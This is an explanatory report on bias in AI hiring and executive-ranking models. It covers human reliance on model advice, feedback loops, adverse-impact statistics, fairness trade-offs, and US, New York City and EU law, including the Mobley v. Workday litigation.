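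Some participants saw grades from a model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. Others saw grades from a model without those features. The rest had no advice, and they favoured women. Grades from the model without those features removed this preference, while grades from the model that favoured men turned it into a preference for men. The researchers had warned participants that relying on that model could lead them to discriminate.

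This shift occurred even though participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time when the grades were far apart. Most would have earned more by always following either model. They may have resisted the models because they had their own views about visible differences between the applicants, such as education and interview scores. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the qualified candidates gave participants little reason to disagree.

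People can also undo a correction. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with either model as without one. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own possible biases. A company could record when directors overrule the model and compare how often they do so in favour of men and of women.

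Reviewers also need to know what to correct. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether a person overseeing a hiring system must accept its maker's definition of fairness. A director who believes a fair list should have the same proportion of women as the candidate pool will correct different rankings from one who wants equal numbers of men and women.

### What recruiters control

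Human review of the final recommendation may come too late if AI has already shaped the criteria. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI at work. Most said that they made the hiring decisions and that AI handled minor tasks. But they also described using it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the decision without the recruiters noticing.

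One recruiter moved the 15% of applicants approved by an AI agent to the next stage "almost blindly", yet felt in control because she was responsible for the result. Another saw no need to double-check the applicants her tool had filtered out. A director described a team that used an AI-written scoring guide without reviewing it. One criterion did not belong in the guide, and the candidates' rankings suffered.

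A board could lose control in the same way. If AI wrote the criteria for a new chief executive based on the careers of past ones, it might require an unbroken career, which would exclude more women than men. Even if the directors then judged the remaining candidates without any help from AI, the search could still be biased.

Many recruiters had not freely chosen to use these tools, because their employers set targets for AI use and applicants were sending more applications, often written with AI. Some recruiters no longer trusted polished résumés and relied more on instinct and on whether a candidate would suit the company's culture, which may bring back human bias. A junior recruiter worried about becoming unable to do the job without ChatGPT. Recruiters with less practice at judging candidates would also find it harder to recognise bad advice.

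The interviews show how recruiters can lose control without realising it, but they don't show how common this is or whether it hurts women. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three they found in other ways. The researchers suggest, but did not test, asking recruiters to explain their own reasoning before seeing AI output. Directors could do this by ranking the candidates themselves before they open the model's list.

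### Balanced shortlists

A company can also change which candidates people see. *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a balanced shortlist leads to balanced choices. More than 4,900 participants each saw eight fictional candidates and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The shortlists contained 25%, 50% or 75% women, and some additional ones matched real-world proportions. The researchers assigned names and pronouns to the profiles at random, so men and women were equally qualified on average.

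With balanced slates, the choices showed no significant gender bias in 10 of the 14 professions. The 10 included plumber, where only 3.5% of workers are women, and software engineering manager, the profession closest to chief executive. Women made up 27% of software engineering managers but received 48% of the recommendations for that job.

| Profession | Women in the profession | Women recommended from a balanced slate |
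|---|---|---|
| Software engineering manager | 27% | 48% |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5.3% | 47% |
| Urologist | 8.7% | 47% |
| Dermatologist | 48.9% | 45% |
| Nanny | 94% | 58% |
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57% | 60% |

The last four professions in the table still showed bias. Participants still preferred female obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies when the proportions changed. When women made up 75% of the slate, male participants favoured men as urologists and dermatologists. In some other professions, male and female participants had opposite preferences that cancelled out in the total.

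A result without significant bias does not prove that participants had no preference. With 100 participants for each balanced slate, chance could move women's share about 4 percentage points in either direction. The test also accounted for how the choices were distributed, so it found bias for urologists but not for orthopaedic surgeons, although women's share was 47% in both. Six participants chose no female urologists, when one or two would be expected by chance.

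The researchers found no significant bias in participants' first choices, but this offers limited reassurance to a board that appoints one person, because first choices provide less data than the full set of recommendations. For obstetrician-gynaecologist, women were 59% of first choices and 60% of all recommendations.

A balanced slate can help even if the board remains biased. In the example archive, boards appoint strong women at half the rate of strong men, and women get one post in nine. If the same boards choose from five strong men and five strong women, a woman gets the post one time in three. An unbiased board would choose a woman half the time.

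A balanced slate goes further than LinkedIn's re-ranking, which matches a list's gender mix to that of the qualified pool. It also requires enough qualified women. The example archive has four strong men for every strong woman, so if every company used balanced slates, each strong woman would appear on four times as many slates as each strong man, on average.

Balancing the shortlist does not protect candidates from biased recommendations. Wilson and colleagues always showed two qualified candidates from each group, and the recommendations still swayed people's choices. A company that balances its shortlist should therefore also remove the model's scores before directors see it.

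### When a model learns from its own choices

A feedback loop occurs when a model influences decisions that become training data for the next model. Suppose another 500 executives become available, with the same mix as the first 1,000: 400 men and 100 women, half of each group strong. Boards choosing as before would appoint 80 men and 10 women. Boards following the ranking would fill all 90 posts with strong men, and women's share of the CEOs on record would fall from 20 in 180, or 11.1%, to 20 in 270, or 7.4%.

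The next model trains on all 1,500 executives. The table shows what happens if this cycle repeats, with 500 new executives and 90 appointments each time.

| Training data | Women among CEOs | Score of strong men | Score of strong women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original archive | 11.1% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| After 90 more appointments | 7.4% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| After 180 more | 5.6% | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| After 270 more | 4.4% | 0.39 | 0.06 |

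Women's scores fall because each new group adds 50 strong women whom nobody appointed. The order on a slate of strong candidates does not change, because the men already ranked first. But the bias becomes harder to overcome. At first, a strong woman would need a further credential that doubled her chance of appointment to match a strong man. After 270 more appointments, she would need one that multiplied it by 6.5.

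The loop stops if the new training data do not depend on the model's decisions, as *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) explains. A developer could leave out every search in which directors saw the ranking, or run some searches without it and train only on those. The scores would then stay near 0.30 and 0.15, so the bias would not grow, but the model would still reflect the boards' original preference.

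Fairer appointments can reverse the trend. If boards appointed equally able men and women at the same rate, women would take 18 of the next 90 posts. The next model would score strong men 0.29 and strong women 0.19. The gap would shrink, but the old records would still affect the ranking. Exploration can also help by producing evidence about people the model would otherwise rank too low to be appointed.

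Another feedback loop arises when the ranking affects who applies. *Fairness in AI* (2024) points out that a system that keeps rejecting women may discourage them from applying. Cleaning the training data would not lead those women to apply, so the company would also have to recruit them.

### Evidence of feedback loops in hiring

The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) says that hiring tools such as Amazon's create "runaway feedback loops". For hiring, the chapter argues that this would happen but does not measure it. Amazon's project is poor evidence for it, because Dastin did not report that the company retrained the tool on the tool's own choices.

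Some conditions for a feedback loop exist. Li and colleagues knew of no commercial hiring algorithm that corrects for the lack of outcome data on applicants who were never interviewed. If an algorithm without this correction also chooses whom to interview, its choices determine which applicants' outcomes the next version can learn from.

Kaya and Bogers report that Jobindex, however, did not retrain its model during the 27 months of the study, so the results of its recommendations did not feed back into the model. Women's representation among the top recommendations even rose slightly, possibly because the mix of CVs in the database changed.

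An ordinary test on past data cannot reveal a feedback loop. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that researchers have to follow a system as it operates, or simulate it over time. In hiring, they would need to follow an employer through several rounds of selection and retraining, which none of these studies did.

A single company appoints too few chief executives for such a loop to develop quickly, but the loop could develop much sooner if a vendor combined records from many companies. At their 2024 rate, S&P 500 companies would make 90 appointments in about 17 months.

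## How is bias in a ranking measured?

A ranking can pass one test for bias and fail another, because each test measures something different. The simplest test compares the selection rates of men and women among real applicants. It requires only each applicant's gender and result. If women are selected less often, the test doesn't show whether the model penalises them, the men have stronger records, or the women applied for more competitive jobs.

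A paired test can identify a cause, because if changing only the name changes the result, the name must be responsible. Most of the tests that found a slight preference for women in language models worked this way. But a paired test misses bias that works through proxies. The model that used career breaks instead of gender would pass, although it put twice as many strong men as strong women in its upper tier. Paired tests also can't be used on some systems, such as those that score how applicants play computer games, because the tester has nothing to swap.

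Comparing error rates shows whether a model overlooks capable women more often than capable men. This requires knowing which candidates were capable, but a company learns how candidates perform in the job only if it appoints them.

A company can also compare the later performance of the men and women it selected. If the women do better, the company may have held them to a higher standard. But women can also do better on average when the standard was the same. Suppose a company appoints everyone with at least a 50% chance of success. Of the men it appoints, half have a 50% chance and half have a 60% chance. Of the women, half have a 50% chance and half have a 90% chance. The women then succeed 70% of the time and the men 55%, even though both had to meet the same 50% threshold. Comparing only the men and women who barely qualified would avoid this problem, but few companies have enough such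 cases.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for selection rates comes from guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978. In the edition published by the EEOC (2024), the agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. Researchers usually add a significance test, to check whether chance could explain the gap. For the boards' decisions in the example archive, the calculation has five steps:

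1. Boards appointed 160 of 800 men, a selection rate of 0.20, and 20 of 200 women, a rate of 0.10.
2. The impact ratio is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5, which is below 0.8.
3. The selection rate for everyone together is 180 / 1,000 = 0.18.
4. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two rates would vary by chance, is √(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/800 + 1/200)) = 0.030.
5. The gap divided by the standard error is *z* = 0.10 / 0.030 = 3.3. The usual threshold is 1.96.

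The archive therefore shows adverse impact. If gender had made no difference to the boards' decisions, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one archive in 1,000.

The two parts of the test prevent different mistakes. Suppose a system recommends 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.6, but *z* is only 0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 50 men and 50 women and the same selection rates, *z* would be 2.04. In a very large pool, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. If a system recommends 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, *z* is 2.8, but the impact ratio is 0.96.

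The test cannot show whether a single CEO appointment was biased. If a board chooses one person from ten men and ten women, the impact ratio for the sex not chosen is always 0, and *z* is always about 1. A company would have to combine the results of many searches or test the model's shortlists instead.

A ranking is also difficult to test because the impact ratio depends on how far down the list the company reads. The table shows this for the model that ranks the whole example archive with the strong men first and the strong women next.

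| Candidates selected from the top | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 500 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 900 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

An auditor who tested only the top 500 would find no adverse impact in a ranking that puts every strong man above every strong woman. The audit should therefore use the cut-offs that the company uses. Under the EEOC guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test to pass or fail candidates may not be enough to justify ranking them by their results.

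When selection rates are high, the impact ratio can also hide a large difference in rejection rates. If a system passes 99% of men and 95% of women, the impact ratio is 0.96, but the system rejects women five times as often as men.

Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than one fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers or if special recruiting has made the pool of female applicants unusual. For example, a campaign that persuades many less experienced women to apply could lower women's selection rate even if the system has not changed.

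The four-fifths rule is losing its official status. OPM, the US government's personnel agency, has removed references to the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule, from its regulations after a June 2026 Justice Department opinion called them unlawful. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on December 8 to rescind the rule. The calculation is still a useful way to describe a gap.

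### How totals hide bias

Suppose a system screens applicants for two jobs, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 for women |
| B | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.5 for men |
| Both | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

The totals show no difference between men and women, although the system strongly favours men for job A and women for job B. If job A is chief executive and job B is personal assistant, the system follows a gender stereotype yet passes the overall test.

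Totals can also show a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the system selects half of the applicants for job C and a tenth of those for job D, regardless of gender. If 300 men and 100 women apply for C, and 100 men and 300 women apply for D, the system selects 160 of the 400 men and 80 of the 400 women. The overall impact ratio is 0.5, although it is 1.0 in each job, because women were more likely than men to apply for the job that was harder to get.

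Measuring each job separately avoids both mistakes, but it leaves fewer applicants for each test. It also increases the number of tests, and some will show a statistically significant gap by chance.

### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues showed how much this choice matters in a real hiring system. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

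Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. Each client's model learned to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random profiles based on how people played. It gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Employers made the final decisions, but the average position attracted 2,404 applications, so a person probably never considered most of the applicants pymetrics did not recommend.

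The overall figures looked acceptable because all the ratios were above 0.8. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. A second calculation combined the results of individual positions and gave impact ratios of 0.84 for Black applicants, 0.87 for Asian applicants and 0.92 for Hispanic applicants.

The researchers then tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who reported their race. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact against them. The figure for Asian applicants was 5.3%. These figures include a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions. Without it, 136 positions (17.6%) would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

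The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 29,320.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports that Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, compared the result to a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. But the bias the researchers found did not cancel out as neatly as it does in jobs A and B. Black applicants still had the lowest selection rate overall, and only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. The totals seem to have hidden large gaps in some positions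 mostly by averaging them with small gaps in others.

The study focuses on race, but an appendix reports results for gender. The models recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men. Adverse impact against women appeared in 17 positions, or 1.75% of those tested, and adverse impact against men in one. The disparity by race was much larger. These results are weak evidence about systems that read résumés, because a game does not record career breaks, previous employers or the other proxies in a résumé.

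The racial pattern also appeared in management jobs, where 5 of the 34 positions with enough data on Black applicants showed adverse impact after the correction.

These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. One possible explanation is that the applicants for a job differed from the people whose data pymetrics used to check the model. Bommasani and colleagues could not examine how the company developed its models, so the cause remains unknown.

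About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. The researchers therefore expect that they undercounted the affected people and positions. The percentages could also be too high or too low if applicants who report their race tend to perform differently from those who don't. The data end in 2022, so they do not describe the tools companies use now.

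The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. They could show that selection rates differed, but not whether the models rejected capable people or whether another method would have served employers equally well with a smaller gap.

### Rejection by every employer

An impact ratio compares groups, so it doesn't show whether the same people are rejected every time. Suppose ten companies each select half of their male and half of their female applicants, which gives each company an impact ratio of 1.0. If the companies decide independently, about one in 1,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all ten. If the companies all use the same model, half of those people will be.

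Bommasani and colleagues looked for this effect among people who had applied to several positions. Of those who applied to four, 10% received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% (about 21 people) received none. For every number of applications, more people received no recommendation than would have if the positions had kept the same overall rejection rates but the decisions had been independent of one another.

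Two features of the system could produce repeated rejections. Different companies shared 42 of the models, so an applicant who failed at one company would automatically fail at another that used the same model. But few people applied to two companies that shared a model. More commonly, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics kept an applicant's results for 330 days.

The researchers compared this pattern with an experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company was about what would be expected if each company decided independently. The researchers take this as a sign that relying on a single vendor causes the excess rejections.

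The comparison is inconclusive. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to appeal equally to each employer, so no invented applicant was a weak candidate everywhere. But real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected more often than others even if every company used its own recruiters. A better comparison would follow real applicants to employers that use different vendors.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

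Even a very good model generally cannot satisfy every measure at once if the records show different success rates for men and women.

Suppose 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women succeed, according to the records. A model gives 50 of the men and 25 of the women a score of 0.8, and everyone else a score of 0.2. The scores are calibrated because 80% of the men and 80% of the women who score 0.8 succeed, as do 20% of the men and 20% of the women who score 0.2. A score therefore means the same for both sexes. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that, unlike most measures of fairness, calibration does not depend on how anyone later uses the scores to make decisions.

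The company selects everyone who scores 0.8. The table compares the results for men and women under this rule and two alternatives.

| | Men | Women, same cut-off | Women, equal error rates | Women, equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, out of 100 | 50 | 25 | 41 | 50 |
| Share of those selected who succeed | 80% | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| Share of successful candidates missed | 20% | 43% | 20% | 29% |
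| Share of unsuccessful candidates selected | 20% | 8% | 20% | 38% |

With the same cut-off, the model misses 15 of the 35 successful women but only 10 of the 50 successful men. The impact ratio for women is 0.5.

To equalise the error rates, a developer would need a different model that selected 28 of the 35 women who would succeed and 13 of the 65 who would not. It would select 41 women, still fewer than the 50 men. Its recommendations would also be less reliable for women, since 68% of the women selected would succeed, compared with 80% of the men.

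The company could instead equalise the selection rates by selecting 25 more women at random from those who scored 0.2. Five of them would succeed. Half of the women selected would then fail, compared with a fifth of the men, and the error rates would still differ.

Equal error rates and equal selection rates conflict for a simple reason. A group's selection rate is

(share who succeed × share of them selected) + (share who fail × share of them selected)

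The share of men selected is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.50. With the same error rates, the share of women selected is 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.41. The two shares can match only if men and women have equal success rates, or if the system selects successful and unsuccessful candidates equally often, in which case it is no better than choosing at random.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three requirements: the scores should be calibrated for each group, the average score of successful candidates should be the same in both groups, and the average score of unsuccessful candidates should also be the same in both groups. In the example, the scores are calibrated, but successful men average 0.68 and successful women 0.54.

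The reason is that calibrated scores must add up to the number of successes in each group. The men's scores add up to 50 and the women's to 35. Let *p* be a group's success rate, *y* the average score of its successful candidates and *x* the average score of the others. Then

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*

Dividing by *p* gives *y* = 1 − *x* × (1 − *p*)/*p*. The fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1 for men and about 1.86 for women. The same *x* and *y* can therefore fit both groups only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the model predicts every outcome correctly. Without perfect predictions, all three requirements can hold only when the groups have the same success rate.

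Alexandra Chouldechova described the same conflict for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which concerns tools that predict whether offenders will reoffend. If men and women succeed at different rates overall, but selected men and women succeed equally often, an imperfect system cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for men and women.

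### When the recorded success rates are biased

The conflict depends on the recorded success rates, which may be wrong. Suppose 50 of the 100 women actually succeeded, the same number as the men, but directors rated 15 of those women as failures. The model would still appear calibrated, because the company would test it against the same ratings. If all 15 had scored 0.2, the true success rate among women with that score would be 40% (30 of 75), twice what the score implies.

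The true error rates would also be worse than the recorded ones. The model would have missed 30 of the 50 successful women, or 60%, instead of the 43% in the table. If the company corrected the ratings and retrained the model, the difference in success rates would disappear. The model could then have equal selection rates, equal error rates and equally meaningful scores at the same time.

In the example archive, the label is appointment, so even scores that copy the boards' bias are perfectly calibrated. Comparing selection rates does not require a label, so biased ratings cannot distort the measurement. But treating equal selection rates as the goal assumes that the men and women in the pool are equally qualified. A company choosing between these measures therefore has to decide how much it trusts its own records.

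## Who has to check hiring models, and who is liable?

In the United States, an employer can be liable for discrimination whether a recruiter or a model makes the choice. A federal court has ruled that the company selling the model may be liable too. Few rules require anyone to check a model before using it. New York City has enforced a bias audit requirement since 2023, and the EU has adopted much broader duties that do not apply yet.

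### Two kinds of discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, prohibits treating someone worse because of sex, race or another protected trait (disparate treatment). It also prohibits using a neutral-looking method that disadvantages a group without adequate justification (disparate impact).

The second idea comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress later wrote it into the statute, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work.

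In the example archive, the model that uses gender is a case of disparate treatment. Changing a strong candidate's gender from male to female lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.15. The model's accuracy would not be a defence. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension plan because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average, but held that the department could not charge an individual woman more for that reason.

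The model that uses career breaks instead of gender would have to be challenged as disparate impact. Title VII divides such a case into three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying an alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

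On the slate of twenty, eight of the ten men and four of the ten women reach the upper tier. That gap is just short of statistical significance, so an applicant would need results from several searches. The company could defend the model by showing that it predicts appointments well, which shows only that it agrees with past boards. In the archive, career breaks are unrelated to ability. An obvious alternative is to drop that feature, which gives every strong candidate a score of 0.27.

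The second step therefore covers the choice of label and features, while the four-fifths calculation concerns only the first step. The law's weakness is that someone has to sue, usually after losing out on a job. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that such lawsuits have been few, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when employers use AI.

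Title VII protects men as well. A company whose language model prefers women to identical men could face claims from the men it rejects.

### Remedies that use gender

Some remedies for a biased ranking could be unlawful. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of sex. Separate cut-offs for men and women, which Lipton and colleagues favoured on technical grounds, closely fit that description if a model's score counts as a test score. Re-ranking carries a similar risk when it decides who gets an interview, because it moves some candidates down based on their sex.

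Reweighing carries less legal risk because the finished model gives a man and a woman with the same features the same score, even though the developer uses gender to weight the training data. It is unsettled whether courts would accept reweighing.

A company also runs less legal risk if it tests and corrects a model before scoring real candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. Removing an irrelevant feature or recruiting more widely is even safer than correcting the model early, because neither changes anyone's result on account of gender.

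### Federal enforcement since 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies, as far as the law allows, to stop using disparate impact. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing hiring algorithms for adverse impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional and had pressured employers into racial discrimination (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*). The office objected to liability for unequal results "without regard to an employer's likely intent" (quoted in Parsons Behle, *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional*,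 2026).

The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* lists three limits that the opinion would place on disparate impact claims. Employers would have to meet only a low bar for business necessity, and applicants would have to provide robust proof of causation and identify an equally effective alternative. If courts adopted the first limit, a company might defend the career-break model just by showing that it predicts appointments. The opinion also rejects the EEOC's rules on voluntary affirmative action, which makes remedies that use gender riskier.

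The DOJ opinion does not change Title VII, and applicants can still bring disparate impact cases, according to Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only on the EEOC. Either way, little changes in practice, because the EEOC had already stopped bringing these cases. Enforcement now depends on private lawsuits and the states.

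### State laws in force

| State | In force since | Main rule for hiring models |
|---|---|---|
| California | October 2025 | Discrimination law covers automated decisions; employers must keep the data for four years |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group; they must tell applicants about the AI |
| Texas | January 2026 | Nobody may develop or use AI with intent to discriminate; disparate impact alone does not prove intent |
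| Connecticut | October 2026 | Employers may not use AI as a defence against discrimination claims |

The Connecticut entry is based on *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Illinois addresses proxies most directly, although zip codes are a better proxy for race than for gender. California does not require employers to test their models, but a court may consider whether they did and what they found, which gives them a reason to look for faults early. The Texas law would hardly apply to a model that copied the boards' preferences without anyone intending it to.

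### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on whether the seller of a hiring tool can be liable began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected for all of them, including one rejection that came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

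News accounts of Mobley's lawsuit list different grounds because the claims have changed. He originally sued over race, age and disability. In November 2025 he asked to add three plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination, and the court allowed the late amendment.

Accounts also differ on whether Workday is an employer or an agent, but a company can be both under the federal laws at issue, which define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 with permission to amend it, as Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.’s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reports. That July, she applied this definition in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She ruled that Workday plausibly qualified as an agent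 because its customers had allegedly handed over to its tools the job of rejecting applicants, a traditional part of hiring.

Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by date of birth and drop everyone over 40, the employer has made the decision, and the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. She also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself.

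The order let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Lin relied partly on allegations of biased training data and on literature that discussed Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool. At that stage, however, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

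In May 2025 the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The court again applied a lenient test, and Workday could ask it to reconsider once both sides had exchanged evidence. Mobley alleged that the algorithms in one product learned only from a company's current employees, and would therefore reproduce that company's existing workforce. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Workday disputes this and told the court that the product only connected employers to other companies' AI.

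The ruling of 22 June 2026 mostly went against Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. She also kept a disability claim based on proxies such as medical leave, which work in the same way as the career breaks that count against women in the archive. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory based on Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

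No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent classes of applicants on grounds of race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments:

- There is no evidence that the tools scored most of the people who joined.
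- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last point would be damaging if it is true, but declarations from people who chose to join a lawsuit are a poor way to compare rejection rates. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

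Better evidence may be hard to get. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman and colleagues. Workday also did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data. Disparate impact law can in principle cover a fault in the training data, but the plaintiffs in this case must prove its effects without Workday's own tests. The ruling also gives other companies a reason to run such tests through their lawyers.

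### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. In the example archive, the median falls just after the top 500, so the impact ratio would be 1.0 despite the model's bias.

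The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. Auditors do not have to examine the training data, the label or how the results are displayed. They may also combine data from different jobs, which can hide gaps within individual jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data.

Many tools fall outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human conclusions. An employer that decides its recruiters remain in charge can skip the audit, even though experiments show that people often follow a model's advice. The rules also protect only people who have applied for a specific job, so a board can rank executives who have not applied without an audit.

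Compliance appears low. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, a missing report does not prove a violation.

Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, as Mills notes, but they have little effect if nobody looks for violations. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

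### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A company that trains its own model for choosing executives is both provider and user.

Several duties address faults that comparing selection rates can miss. Providers must examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, so the developer of the CEO model would have to write down that it treats being appointed as a measure of ability. If a system keeps learning while in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.

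Employers must monitor how the system works, tell candidates about its use and assign trained people to oversee it. The provider must design it so that these overseers can recognise their tendency to rely on it too much. This requirement indirectly affects how results are displayed, but the Act has no rule on how much attention each candidate receives.

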